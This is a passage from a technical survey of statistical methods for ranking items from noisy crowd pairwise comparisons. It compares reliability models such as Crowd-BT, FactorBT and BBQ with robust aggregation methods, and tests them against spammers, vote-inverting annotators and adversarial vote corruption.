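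If the annotator really does guess 20% of the time, no single multiplier fits both easy and hard pairs. A multiplier of 0.51 matches the errors on easy pairs but underestimates the annotator's reliability on hard ones. For nearly tied pairs, it gives each vote about 26% of the weight of a faithful annotator's vote (0.51²), when the correct weight is 64% (0.8²).

The formulas also respond differently to surprising votes. Suppose the annotator picks the weaker item in the easy pair. For a faithful annotator, this vote would pull the two ratings together with a force of 0.98, measured by the slope of the log probability. With h = 0.9 the force is only 0.12, because the mixture treats the vote as a probable slip. With m = 0.8 it is 0.77. Occasional lapses by otherwise careful people therefore affect the ratings more in a multiplier model.

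Because the mixture caps h at 1, it cannot represent an annotator who is more consistent than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. A multiplier can, since it can go above 1 unless the analyst limits it. Easy pairs are the best guide to which formula suits a crowd. Frequent mistakes on them suggest lapses, which favours the mixture, while very few mistakes suggest differences in perception, which favours the multiplier.

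### Position bias

If the platform randomises the sides, Crowd-BT gives an annotator who always picks the item on the left an h near 0.5 and ignores their votes, which loses no information. However, the model does lose information about annotators who favour one side only some of the time.

Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, address this with a model called FactorBT:

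P(annotator picks i) = w p + (1 − w) s.

Here w is the share of votes in which the annotator judges the items, and s is the chance that the annotator picks i when responding only to something irrelevant, such as its position. The model estimates w and the strength of the bias for each annotator.

Suppose an annotator judges properly 60% of the time and otherwise picks the item on the left. With a score gap of 2, the annotator picks the better item 93% of the time when it is on the left and 53% of the time when it is on the right. Crowd-BT fits only the average, 73%, and gives every vote the same h of 0.8. FactorBT can infer that every vote for the item on the right was a real judgement, and it counts those votes in full. A vote for the item on the left has a 57% chance of being a real judgement if that item is the better one, and only a 15% chance if it is the worse one.

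The same formula can handle other irrelevant features if the project has recorded them. Bugakova and colleagues at the search company Yandex applied it to comparisons of search results, where some annotators could recognise and favour Yandex's own pages. But FactorBT can't reverse the votes of an inverting annotator, because w can't be negative.

The individual biases are also hard to estimate. In a simulation with about 40 votes per annotator and two irrelevant features, the estimated bias strengths correlated with the true ones at only 0.50 and 0.47. The estimated ratings correlated with the true ratings at 0.92, yet Bugakova and colleagues report a pairwise accuracy of 0.51, barely better than guessing. These last two figures seem inconsistent.

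*OSCAR* (2026) models AI judges with both a multiplier and a position bias. It adds the position effect to the multiplied rating gap inside the logistic function, so position influences every vote to some extent and matters most on close pairs. Leaving position out of the model can make a good judge look almost random. In one calculation with a true multiplier of 1, the fitted multiplier fell to 0.08 as the position effect rose from 0 to 4, but it stayed at 1 when the model included position.

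### Prior beliefs about annotators

An annotator who has cast only a few votes can easily get an extreme reliability estimate. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, deal with this by starting from a prior belief about each annotator and letting the votes revise it. In their model, called BBQ, an annotator of quality q judges the items with probability q and flips a coin otherwise:

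P(annotator picks i) = q p + (1 − q)/2.

This is Crowd-BT's formula with h = (1 + q)/2, restricted to values of h from 0.5 to 1. BBQ can therefore ignore inverting annotators but can't learn from them by reversing their votes. The restriction also rules out the exact mirror solution, which would need negative values of q. It doesn't protect against a crowd in which most people invert, because the ratings would still tend to follow the majority and the honest minority would look like guessers.

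The method first calculates the probability that each vote was a real judgement. For an annotator with q = 0.9, a vote for a favourite that leads by 2 has a 94% chance of being real, and a vote for the underdog has a 68% chance. If the lead is 4, a vote for the underdog has only a 24% chance. The method then uses these probabilities as fractions of a vote to update the ratings and each q, and repeats. No round can make the fit worse, but the process may stop at a solution that isn't the best.

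The prior on q has the same effect as adding ten votes from each annotator, nine of them real judgements and one a coin flip. An annotator who has not voted yet therefore has a q of 0.9, whereas BoRaEM, with its pull towards 0, treats a new annotator more like a guesser.

BBQ's estimate of an annotator's reliability, q, starts high and falls slowly even if the annotator is guessing. If someone guesses on pairs with a gap of 2 and picks the favourite exactly half the time, the estimated q is still 0.67 after 20 votes, which is about the average in the reading-difficulty data. It drops to 0.53 after 40 votes and 0.27 after 200. A prior that favoured lower values of q would identify this person sooner, but it would also discount more of the votes from careful people who answer only a few questions.

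## When estimating reliability helps and when it hurts

Estimating reliability helps most when annotators differ greatly and each has cast enough votes for the differences to be measurable. If some annotators invert their votes, a reliability model can beat plain Bradley-Terry, which weights all annotators equally, even when votes are scarce. If nobody inverts and each person has judged only a handful of pairs, the reliability estimates can be so noisy that plain Bradley-Terry does better.

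### Simulated crowds with and without inverting annotators

In August 2026, Shejole and colleagues tested their method, BoRaEM, against Crowd-BT, the heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model and several equal-weight methods. They simulated 500 annotators comparing 100 items, and raised the total number of votes from 2,000 (4 per annotator) to 100,000 (200 per annotator). In one version, the annotators' reliability multipliers were spread evenly from −1 (inverts every preference) to 1 (faithful). In the other, they ran from 0 (guesses) to 1, so nobody inverted preferences.

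When the crowd included inverting annotators, equal-weight methods did poorly at every number of votes. The reliability models did well throughout, and BoRaEM did better than Crowd-BT with fewer than 4,000 votes.

When there were no inverting annotators, plain Bradley-Terry and Rank Centrality did better with few votes, and the reliability models overtook them as votes accumulated. Shejole and colleagues don't say how many votes this took, but they report that Crowd-BT trailed the other two reliability models up to about 10,000 votes, or 20 per annotator.

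They attribute the early disadvantage to the number of parameters the models must estimate. Plain Bradley-Terry has 100 ratings to fit, and a reliability model adds 500 multipliers. With 2,000 votes, plain Bradley-Terry has 20 votes per parameter, while the reliability model has about 3.

The possible gain is also much smaller when no annotator inverts their votes. On nearly tied pairs, the multiplier has the same effect as c in the mixture formula, so we can again compare the average squared multiplier with the square of the average. For multipliers spread evenly from 0 to 1, these are 1/3 and 1/4, so even knowing every annotator's reliability exactly would save only a quarter of the votes. For multipliers spread evenly from −1 to 1, the average square is still 1/3, but the average is zero because faithful and inverted votes cancel out. Equal weighting then discards nearly all the information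 in the votes, so there is little to lose by estimating reliability.

The average multiplier of a crowd of 500 will typically be about 0.026 above or below zero, so the pooled votes lean very slightly towards the right order or its reverse. In the simulation that spread 25,000 votes over up to 8,000 annotators, equal-weight methods got worse as the number of annotators rose, even though they ignore who cast each vote. This may be because the average of a larger crowd is closer to zero, typically within about 0.006 for 8,000 annotators, so the pooled votes lean even less.

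The reliability models' high scores are surprising, because in a crowd this evenly split the mirror solution should reverse about half of the rankings and bring the average Kendall's tau close to zero. Unless the simulated crowds happened to contain more good annotators than bad ones, the team must have corrected the reversed rankings or ignored direction when scoring.

Their test of starting values on the face-age votes points to the same explanation. Starting every annotator at a negative multiplier performed as well as starting at the positive multiplier of the same size, even though a negative start should reverse the ranking.

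### How many votes each annotator needs

Suppose one annotator guesses and another is right 80% of the time, and we check both against known answers. The table shows how often each would reach a given pass mark. The vote counts other than 10 are roughly the averages in the sparsest simulation, the reading passages and the face-age data.

| Votes per annotator | Pass mark | Guesser passes | 80%-accurate annotator passes |
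|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6% | 41% |
| 10 | 8 | 5% | 68% |
| 19 | 14 | 3% | 84% |
| 61 | 40 | 1% | Over 99% |

With four votes per annotator, a test strict enough to exclude most guessers also excludes 59% of the good annotators. With 61 votes each, the test keeps few guessers and excludes few good annotators.

A reliability model has a harder job than this because it has no answer key. It judges annotators against ratings that it is estimating from the same votes, so poor ratings lead to poor reliability estimates. When Shejole and colleagues increased the number of items from 50 to 2,500 without adding votes, the reliability models got worse beyond about 1,000 items. (The paper gives 20,000 annotators and 1,000 votes for this test. That would leave most annotators with no votes at all, so the two numbers are probably the wrong way round.)

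Estimating an annotator's reliability should start to help roughly when the estimate's standard error falls below the typical error from assuming that everyone is average. When multipliers are spread from 0 to 1, that typical error is their standard deviation, 0.29. For an annotator with a multiplier of 0.5 who judges pairs with a true gap of 2, the standard error of the estimated multiplier would be 0.56 after 4 votes, 0.26 after 19 and 0.14 after 61 if the ratings were known. The crowd average is therefore a better guide to this annotator's reliability than their own record up to about 15 votes. If the gaps are only 1, each vote provides less information about the annotator, and the break-even point is about 51 votes.

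For 500 annotators, those break-even points correspond to about 7,500 and 25,500 total votes. This range is rough because the real crossover depends on the spread of the ratings and on how each method handles annotators with few votes.

A method can avoid much of the harm by treating annotators as average until their votes show otherwise. The Bayesian model BBQ comes close to this by starting everyone at the same high quality. In tests by Aczel and colleagues on image-compression votes, BBQ and an equal-weight Bayesian fit performed similarly when there were few annotators or few votes from each, and BBQ did better as those numbers rose. Crowd-BT could do worse than the equal-weight fit when data were scarce, and it failed to converge with only one or two annotators.

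### What ignoring reliability costs in ordinary labelling

The theory is clearest for questions with two possible answers, such as whether an image is suitable for children. In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) analyse a crowd in which a share q of the workers are "hammers", who are always right, and the rest are "spammers", who guess.

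To reach a given accuracy, majority voting needs a number of answers per question proportional to 1/q², while a method that learns who is reliable needs a number proportional to 1/q. These factors are 9 and 3 if a third of the workers are hammers (q = 1/3), and 100 and 10 if a tenth are (q = 1/10). The same factors apply to votes on nearly tied pairs.

Their method doesn't need to know any worker's reliability in advance. It repeats two steps:

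1. For each question, add up the answers, counting each in proportion to the worker's current weight.
2. For each worker, raise the weight if their answers agree with these totals and lower it if they disagree.

The method estimates how much to trust a worker's answer to one question using only that worker's answers to other questions. Otherwise, the answer would be part of the evidence for its own reliability.

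Karger and colleagues prove that, apart from constant factors, no method can do better than 1/q for every kind of crowd, even if it chooses each new worker's questions based on earlier answers. This is because workers in their model come once and leave, so the project can't send more questions to the good ones. The result doesn't rule out gains from active samplers such as Hybrid-MST, because in the model all questions are equally hard and an answer to one reveals nothing about another, whereas in a ranking some pairs are more informative than others.

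The advantage of learning reliability appears only above a threshold. If each question gets l answers and each worker answers r questions, the threshold is

(l − 1)(r − 1)q² = 1.

Below it, Karger and colleagues found in simulations that repeating the two steps made the errors worse. Stopping after the first round, which is essentially a majority vote, worked better. They saw similar behaviour in other methods that estimate reliability.

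If a third of the workers are hammers and each worker answers four questions, a project needs at least five answers per question to get above the threshold. If each worker answers 19 questions, two answers per question are enough. If only a tenth of the workers are hammers, the requirements rise to 35 answers per question for the smaller workload and 7 for the larger. These numbers don't transfer directly to rankings, where votes on one pair also give information about other pairs, but the model should still need more overlap between annotators when each annotator casts fewer votes.

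Xie and colleagues prove a related result for pairwise comparisons. If annotators differ in reliability, a model that allows for this gives more precise ratings than one that assumes they are all equally reliable. The theorem assumes that the reliability model is correct and that a fixed set of annotators keeps voting. It therefore applies once each annotator has cast many votes, and is consistent with plain Bradley-Terry doing better when each has cast four.

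### Small gains on real votes

On real data without added spammers, estimating reliability has improved rankings only slightly. Shejole and colleagues used the 250,249 face-age votes from 4,091 people and 11,763 of the reading-difficulty votes. The table shows Kendall's tau between the estimated rankings and the actual ages of the people pictured or the passages' standard reading levels.

| Method | Face ages | Reading passages |
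|---|---|---|
| Rank Centrality (equal weights) | 0.558 | 0.289 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry (equal weights) | 0.575 | 0.341 |
| FactorBT | 0.579 | 0.368 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.579 | 0.378 |
| Heterogeneous Bradley-Terry | 0.579 | 0.369 |
| BoRaEM | 0.580 | 0.370 |

For the faces, the best reliability model raised the share of pairs in the right order from 79.0% to 79.2%. The people who collected this dataset had already removed annotators who failed on pairs with large age differences, so few guessers were left in the data. For the passages, the share rose from 68.0% to 70.0%. In both cases, the choice between the two equal-weight methods made a bigger difference than modelling reliability.

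Estimating reliability worked better on the passages than on the faces, even though the passage annotators cast only about 19 votes each, against 61 for the faces. More votes help a model tell annotators apart, but the possible gain depends on how much the annotators differ. Screened annotators can differ too little for the model to improve the ratings much, even with many votes from each.

Xie and colleagues also find small gains, but a different model performs best. On the reading passages, they report a tau of 0.340 for plain Bradley-Terry, 0.354 for Crowd-BT and 0.375 for the heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model. They describe this test as partly simulated, although their result for plain Bradley-Terry nearly matches that of Shejole and colleagues. The two papers' results for Crowd-BT differ by 0.024, which is more than the 0.014 that Crowd-BT gains over plain Bradley-Terry in Xie and colleagues'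 test. Differences in software, settings or data preparation may therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

Xie and colleagues also used 8,700 comparisons from 300 people judging which of two images had more dots. Tau was 0.917 for plain Bradley-Terry, 0.922 for the heterogeneous model and 0.894 for Crowd-BT. The 30 images form 435 pairs, so the heterogeneous model ordered about one more pair correctly than plain Bradley-Terry, and Crowd-BT about five fewer. Modelling reliability with Crowd-BT therefore gave slightly worse results than weighting everyone equally, even though each person contributed about 29 comparisons.

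Speed may matter more to some projects than differences of this size. On the face-age votes, plain Bradley-Terry took 0.9 seconds, BoRaEM took 6.6 and Crowd-BT took 138.

### Adding spammers to the face-age and reading data

Shejole and colleagues then added simulated spammers to the real votes. The number of spammers ranged from 10% to 80% of the number of original annotators, so they made up at most 44% of the crowd. Each spammer cast as many votes on average as a real annotator. Some runs added random annotators, some added annotators who always chose the same side, some added inverting annotators, and some added equal numbers of each type.

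The table shows the estimated damage from each type. Each figure is the number of votes from the original crowd that would be as informative about nearly tied pairs as the whole contaminated dataset, expressed as a percentage of the original number of votes. The calculation assumes that the original annotators are faithful, that the platform randomly assigns items to sides, and that inverting annotators reverse the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

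| Added annotators | Equal weights, 9% of crowd added | Equal weights, 44% added | Every annotator's behaviour known, 44% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91% | 56% | 100% |
| Always the same side | 91% | 56% | 100% |
| Inverting | 74% | 2% | 180% |
| Equal mixture | 85% | 30% | 127% |

Random and position-biased votes dilute the real ones, and a model that recognises them can recover all the information in the original votes. Inverted votes do far more damage when all votes are weighted equally. Each face originally took part in about 55 comparisons, but if 44% of annotators inverted their votes, the data would hold only about as much information as one comparison per face. A model that identified these annotators and flipped their votes would have more information than the original votes contained.

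The results broadly fit this pattern. On the face-age data, BoRaEM, the heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model and its Thurstone version remained the most accurate as the spammers' share rose to 44%. Crowd-BT and FactorBT came next, while plain Bradley-Terry and Rank Centrality lost a lot of accuracy. BARP also did, because it estimates each annotator's bias towards particular groups of items but not their general reliability. Annotator-specific parameters are not enough if they can't describe the kind of bad vote in the data.

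The paper lists FactorBT among the robust methods in one place and among those that degrade in another. It would not be surprising if FactorBT had some trouble with inverting annotators, since it can't flip their votes.

Inverting annotators could do more harm than the table assumes. Suppose they always pick the wrong item, however close the pair. With 80 of them for every 100 original annotators (44% of the total), the right item keeps its majority only if more than 90% of the original votes were correct, so it would lose on most close pairs. A reliability model that starts by trusting everyone might then settle on the mirror solution. The test of starting values suggests that the scoring ignored reversals, which would make the reported robustness at 44% less reassuring.

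### Spammers who agree with each other

Crowd-BT handled position-biased annotators less well in earlier tests by Bugakova and colleagues, who developed FactorBT. They added spammers to the reading-difficulty data, each of whom judged 22 pairs and always chose the first passage, until there were as many spammers as real annotators. Only FactorBT's accuracy remained stable. FactorBT was also the most accurate method before they added any spammers, which they take as a sign that some real annotators favoured one side. In tests by Shejole and colleagues on data from the same source, Crowd-BT was more accurate than FactorBT.

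The way the pairs were shown could explain part of the disagreement. Bugakova and colleagues used about ten votes on each of 1,424 comparison tasks. If each task always showed the same passage first, annotators who chose the first passage would all vote for the same item, and Crowd-BT could wrongly rate them as reliable because they agreed. If the order varied between annotators, their votes would split between the two items and look random.

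Bugakova and colleagues also used two sets of search results in which they knew which search engine should win. In the first, 194 people cast 2,660 votes, about 14 each, on 133 queries, comparing Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth. When the researchers added spammers who always chose the left-hand page, only FactorBT and plain Bradley-Terry still ranked Google higher at every level of spam. Crowd-BT, which estimates reliability, ranked the wrong engine higher at one or more levels, so it did worse here than plain Bradley-Terry, which ignores reliability.

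In the second set, Yandex answered the real query and Google answered a spoiled version of it, such as "Tom" instead of "Tom and Jerry". Half of the added spammers chose the left-hand page and half always chose Yandex. This time FactorBT and Crowd-BT both picked the right winner, and Crowd-BT looked more stable. Bugakova and colleagues do not explain why, but the spammers who favoured Yandex were always right because Yandex had the better results, so Crowd-BT would have rated them as highly reliable. That helped in this dataset, but it would have done harm if Google's results had been better.

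### Screened and unscreened annotators

Aczel and colleagues tested the methods on real differences between annotators instead of simulated spammers. The annotators compared images from 28 compression systems. Some annotators had passed checks of their colour vision, contrast sensitivity and display, and others were unscreened. The researchers resampled the annotators 10,000 times and recorded how often each method picked the same winner as the official ranking from a 2024 image-compression contest.

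| Annotators | Equal weights | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| Both groups | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

With screened annotators, all the methods nearly always found the winner, and Crowd-BT did slightly worse than weighting all annotators equally. With unscreened annotators, some of whom agreed with the final ranking less than half the time, both reliability models helped, and BBQ helped much more than Crowd-BT.

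Estimating reliability had a much smaller effect on the whole ranking. For unscreened annotators, Kendall's tau was 0.837 with equal weights, 0.838 with Crowd-BT and 0.843 with BBQ. For screened annotators, it was 0.921 with equal weights. Using screened annotators therefore improved the ranking far more than estimating reliability did, although the two groups may have differed in ways other than passing the checks.

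Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, a company that offers this kind of evaluation and paid for the image study. But their main results agree with the other tests, including the finding that estimating reliability does not help when annotators are uniformly good.

Crowd-BT did worst on the largest dataset that Aczel and colleagues tested, which has over 100,000 comparisons of chatbots. It picked the reference winner in 82.7% of resamples, compared with 97.4% for equal weights and 98.5% for BBQ. Based on its results in the image study, they suggest that Crowd-BT performs poorly when annotators make fewer than 40 comparisons each. Collecting more votes doesn't fix this if they come from new annotators. The software may also have contributed to the poor result, because their version of Crowd-BT uses gradient descent, which isn't guaranteed to find the best fit.

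## Robust aggregation that does not estimate who is reliable

Changing how votes are combined can keep items in the right order without estimating anyone's reliability, as long as honest votes outnumber bad ones. Some methods need this majority on each pair, and others need it between any two groups of items. Most of these methods protect the order better than the gaps between ratings, and none can detect whether the majority is honest.

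### Counting wins

The simplest alternative is to count each item's wins and rank the items by their totals. Shah and Wainwright prove that, for any pattern of win probabilities, this recovers the order of the items' chances of beating an item picked at random, provided that people are equally likely to compare every pair.

Their guarantee concerns finding the best K of n items. If people compare each pair m times on average, the K items with the most wins are almost certainly the right ones when the average win rates of the Kth item and the next one down differ by at least

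8 √(log n / (nm)).

If the difference is at most 1/7 of that square root, every method fails at least one time in seven in the hardest cases. Counting is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, but the gap between the constants 8 and 1/7 corresponds to a roughly 3,100-fold difference in the number of votes.

The guarantee covers crowds with bad annotators because the crowd's pooled preferences count as the truth. Evenly spread random votes leave the true order unchanged, but if 60% of annotators invert their votes, the guarantee applies to the reversed ranking.

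In simulations with 500 items, Shah and Wainwright also found that counting always identified the top 125 when there were enough votes, even when the crowd contained two groups with opposite preferences. Spectral MLE, an algorithm designed for Bradley-Terry data, often failed when the votes didn't follow that model. But every pair had the same number of votes, so a plain Bradley-Terry fit would have given the same order as counting. The simulations therefore show a weakness of Spectral MLE, not an advantage of counting over Bradley-Terry.

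Counting wins can rank items badly wrong when some face harder opponents than others. Suppose A has a rating of 1 and always meets opponents rated 2, while B has a rating of 0 and always meets opponents rated −1. Even with no bad votes, A wins 27% of its comparisons and B wins 73%, so counting puts B first. Counting also works poorly with samplers such as Hybrid-MST, which favour close pairs, because items that mostly meet their equals all win about half the time.

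### Choosing the ranking that agrees with the most votes

*Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (Zhang and Chen, 2025, revised 2026) introduces MASTER, a method that doesn't need such an even design. MASTER gives each possible ranking one point for every vote that agrees with it and chooses the ranking with the most points.

Suppose A beats B by 6 votes to 3, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 6 + 6 + 4 = 16 of the 27 votes, and no other ranking agrees with more than 14. MASTER therefore ranks A above C, despite the narrow majority for C over A.

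MASTER produces only an order, without showing how far apart the items are or how often one would beat another, so it can't repair gaps that random votes have compressed. But the compression can't distort the order, because MASTER doesn't use the size of the gaps to place items. In the earlier four-item tree, where random votes made Bradley-Terry put B above A, three rankings would tie for the most points, and they don't all put A and B in the same order. The order of A and B would stay undecided until someone compared the two directly.

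Finding the best ranking is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Even ten items have 3.6 million possible orders. Zhang and Chen first solve an approximate version of the problem with ordinary optimisation. They then take three neighbouring items at a time, try all six orders, and keep any improvement. This may miss the best ranking, but their theory only requires one that scores at least as well as the true ranking. In their simulations, the search found such a ranking more than 95% of the time.

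If each of N raters compares one pair, and no pair is much more likely to come up than another, the share of item pairs that MASTER puts in the wrong order is at most of the order of

n log n / (N q²).

Here q is the smallest margin on any pair, where a pair's margin is the better item's chance of winning minus its chance of losing. Doubling the votes halves the bound, and halving q quadruples it, so a single nearly tied pair can make the bound useless. For example, if 100 items follow the Bradley-Terry model and are evenly spaced over a range of 4, neighbours have a margin of 0.02, and the bound exceeds 100% until there are over a million votes, ignoring constant factors.

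### What guessers and inverters do to MASTER's assumption

Zhang and Chen assume that, on every pair, each rater is more likely to favour the better item. Raters can differ in how strongly they favour it, but a rater who guesses or consistently picks the worse item violates the assumption.

The method can still work because it depends on the total vote across all annotators. Suppose 60 faithful annotators each choose A over B 70% of the time, 20 guess, and 20 invert their choices. The faithful annotators give A an expected lead of 24 votes, the guessers add nothing, and the inverting annotators take away 8, which leaves A ahead by 16. If the inverting annotators always chose B instead, the lead would fall to 4. The true ranking has the highest expected score as long as the better item in every pair keeps an expected lead, although guessers add noise that takes more votes to overcome.

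If each vote comes from a different person drawn at random from this mixed crowd, the theorem applies, because each vote is still more likely to go to the better item. The margin q shrinks by the factor c from the mixture formula, so the number of votes needed again grows as 1/c². The theorem does not cover targeted voters, who can overturn the majority on the pairs they choose.

### MASTER in simulations and on tennis results

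Zhang and Chen simulated about two votes per pair, with some pairs up to 1.7 times as likely to come up as others. For 100 items, the table shows the percentage of pairs each method put in the wrong order.

| Chance that a rater picks the better item | Counting wins | Bradley-Terry | MASTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies from 55% to 95% between raters | 8.9 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| About 80% within each half of the ranking, 70% between halves | 12.5 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
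| Follows the Bradley-Terry model | 7.1 | 3.8 | 6.5 |

MASTER made far fewer errors than Bradley-Terry in the first two simulations, but differences between raters don't explain this. Each simulated rater cast one vote, so the first simulation is statistically the same as one in which everyone is right 75% of the time. Bradley-Terry does worse because the best item is no more likely to beat the worst item than to beat the second best. In the second simulation, large differences in quality are harder to judge than many small ones.

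When the votes followed the Bradley-Terry model, MASTER made about 1.7 times as many errors as the Bradley-Terry fit. None of the simulations includes annotators who guess or invert their votes. With guessers added, distant pairs would still be easier to judge than close ones, so Bradley-Terry would probably keep much of its advantage if the comparison graph were reasonably even.

Another set of simulations tested much more uneven sampling. Each rater ranked three to five items, and 80% of the raters saw items from only one half of the ranking. Counting put 32% to 37% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for random ordering. With 100 items and votes that followed the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer rankings, the error rate was 2.4% for fitting that model and 5.8% for MASTER. When judgements of the better half were ten times as noisy, the error rate rose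 to 20.4% for fitting Plackett-Luce and 8.9% for MASTER.

The methods also differ on men's tennis results from 2000 to 2018, where only 7% of the possible pairings among 875 players took place. Counting wins put David Ferrer fourth, ahead of Andy Murray. Bradley-Terry and MASTER both put Murray fourth, behind Novak Djokovic, Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal. But Bradley-Terry ranked Andy Roddick fifth, which Zhang and Chen attribute to his five wins in nine matches against Djokovic. MASTER gives a win over the top player no more weight than any other win, and it left Roddick out of the top ten. This equal weighting also limits how much a few false wins over a top item can change the ranking.

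### Finding bad votes through inconsistent cycles

An analyst can look for votes that don't fit the rest instead of changing how votes count. Suppose the votes put A 1 point above B and B 1 point above C, so A should be 2 points above C, but the direct votes put A 1 point below C. The discrepancy around the loop is 3 points, so at least one of the three comparisons must be wrong.

HodgeRank finds the ratings with the smallest total squared error, and whatever it can't fit is the inconsistent, or cyclic, part of the data. With three items and a discrepancy of 3 around the loop, each pair is off by 1, so the errors don't show which pair is bad. If people also compare a fourth item with the other three, and those votes are consistent with the two good pairs, the bad pair is off by 1.5, the four pairs that share an item with it by 0.75, and the remaining pair by 0. If the comparisons form a tree,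 there are no loops, so the ratings fit any votes exactly and the errors can't reveal a bad pair.

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Statistical Ranking*, turned this into a way of detecting individual bad votes. They record each vote as y = +1 or −1 and give it its own correction γ. The software then minimises

½ Σ (y − (rᵢ − rⱼ) − γ)² + λ Σ |γ|,

where both sums run over all votes. The penalty λ keeps most corrections at zero, so the software prefers a few large corrections to many small ones. Votes with non-zero corrections are suspected outliers, and the analyst can drop them and fit the ratings again.

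In a simulation with 16 items and 1,000 votes, Xu and colleagues reversed between 5% and 50% of the votes. When they reversed 20%, a randomly chosen reversed vote looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one 99.6% of the time. That rate fell to 90% when they reversed 40%, and to chance at 50%. With 5,000 votes and 40% reversed, the rate was 98%.

The simulation was easier than real data because every vote that wasn't reversed was correct. Under the Bradley-Terry model, faithful annotators choose the weaker item 38% of the time when the two items' scores differ by 0.5. Setting the penalty to λ = 1, one of the values Xu and colleagues suggest, would flag every vote against the fitted order, including all of these faithful votes for the weaker item.

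Dropping minority votes widens the estimated gaps, so the result depends on how many the analyst drops. If a pair has a true gap of 2 and 20 of its 100 votes are guesses, the estimated gap shrinks to 1.42. Dropping 10 of the 20 or so minority votes raises it to about 2.1, and dropping 15 raises it to 2.9. Guesses that happened to match the majority stay in the data either way.

Flagged votes don't necessarily come from careless people. In one image comparison by Xu and colleagues, 7 people preferred the first picture and 4 the second. After they removed the 5% most suspicious votes across all the pairs for that source image, the second picture ranked higher. They then asked 20 more people in a laboratory, and 80% preferred the second. They attribute the disagreement to some people looking only at the foreground, where the second picture was blurred, and others looking at the whole image.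 The laboratory result supports the correction for that pair, but the example also shows that an honest difference in attention can look like an outlier.

### When every vote on some pairs may be false

Coordinated false votes need not create any inconsistent cycles. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) studies an adversary who knows the true ratings and can replace all the results on some links of the comparison graph.

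In their example, people compare seven of the ten pairs among five items. The adversary wants to promote two of the items, and falsifies the results for the three compared pairs that match one of those two against one of the other three. The false results are exactly what honest votes would produce if both promoted items had ratings 1.25 higher. The item that was last moves up to second place, and the results for all seven pairs agree perfectly with the false ratings.

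Agarwal and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited votes per link, the true ratings are recoverable if and only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, honest links between the groups outnumber false ones. In a tree, some splits have only one link between the groups, so a single false link makes recovery impossible. Two of the real datasets they examined, which have been used to test ranking methods, were also vulnerable to a single false link.

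Recovery can fail even when most of each item's links are honest. If the items of a complete graph are split into two equal groups, about half of each item's links cross the split, and falsifying half of those takes only a quarter of the item's links. For random graphs with enough links, Agarwal and colleagues show that recovery is possible if less than a quarter of every item's links are false, and that an adversary who can falsify more than a quarter can prevent it.

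Their algorithm looks for short inconsistent cycles, each of which must contain a false link. It gives every link a suspicion score between 0 and 1, requires the scores in each of these cycles to add up to at least 1, and limits the total score of each item's links. It then deletes the links with the highest scores and fits the ratings to the rest.

The guarantee for this algorithm is much weaker than the quarter threshold. It holds only if at most a fraction log d / (125 log n) of each item's links are false, where n is the number of items and d is the average number of links per item. Even if every pair of items is linked, that is about 0.8%, or less than one link per item unless there are more than about 125 items. The algorithm did better in simulations with 50 items. Its error stayed roughly flat as the false share rose from 5%, until the share became too large for the filter, whereas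 ordinary Bradley-Terry fits got steadily worse.

This approach suits fraud confined to certain pairs. It works less well against spammers whose votes are scattered across the graph, because they affect most pairs. If 10% of annotators are bad and each pair has 15 votes, 79% of pairs contain at least one bad vote. The method also needs many votes per pair, because the win rate from a single vote is 0 or 1 and gives almost no information about the gap between the two items.

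Datar and colleagues designed a filter that removes bad voters rather than bad links. Each voter compares an item with all its neighbours in the graph, and the filter removes groups of voters whose answers about that item are too far from the median. It does this separately for each item, without rating anyone's overall reliability. In theory it works as long as bad voters are a minority, but with the thresholds from the proof it would do nothing for fewer than about 10²¹ items, so the experiments used looser ones. In simulations with 200 items, the Kendall's tau of Rank Centrality fell close to 0 when about 30% of voters always chose the worse item. The filter did better than Rank Centrality against every strategy tested. Against the strategy that harmed the filter most, in which bad voters all followed the same random ranking, its error was about half that of Rank Centrality.

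### Limiting how much one person can change

A cap on votes per person limits the damage from heavy voters without judging their answers. In the earlier example, 200 extra votes for one of 100 equal chatbots raised its rating by 1.1. If each account could cast only 10 votes, a person with one account would raise it by about 0.1, and would need 20 accounts to have the original effect.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) suggests basing the cap on votes per user on how many votes ordinary users cast, such as the median. This can discard many honest votes. If 60 people cast 5 votes each and 40 cast 45 each, a cap at the median of 5 discards about three quarters of the votes. A low cap also makes it harder to estimate anyone's reliability. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes that manipulation is still difficult to detect when a group of users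 shares the work.

Other systems limit each contributor's influence in the calculation itself. *Solidago* (2022) describes the scoring software of Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare videos. Its components limit any contributor's effect on the result to a fixed multiple of their voting right, however many comparisons they make. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proves that a related method has this property, and finds that a tighter limit requires more participants to recover even a unanimous preference.

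Regularization, such as adding the imaginary opponent, mainly helps when an item has few votes. If a new item wins its only three comparisons against average opponents, adding the imaginary opponent at full weight makes its rating 1.4 instead of infinite. For the chatbot with 300 wins out of 400, the rating changes by less than 0.01. Regularization also pulls ratings together, which adds to the compression from random votes.

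The table shows which bad annotators each method can stop. Position-biased annotators behave like random ones if the platform randomises the sides.

| Method | Random | Inverting | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting wins, with evenly sampled pairs | Keeps the order | Keeps the order if the better item still leads on each pair | No protection |
| MASTER | Keeps the order | Keeps the order if the better item still leads on each pair | Only while honest votes prevail on the targeted pairs |
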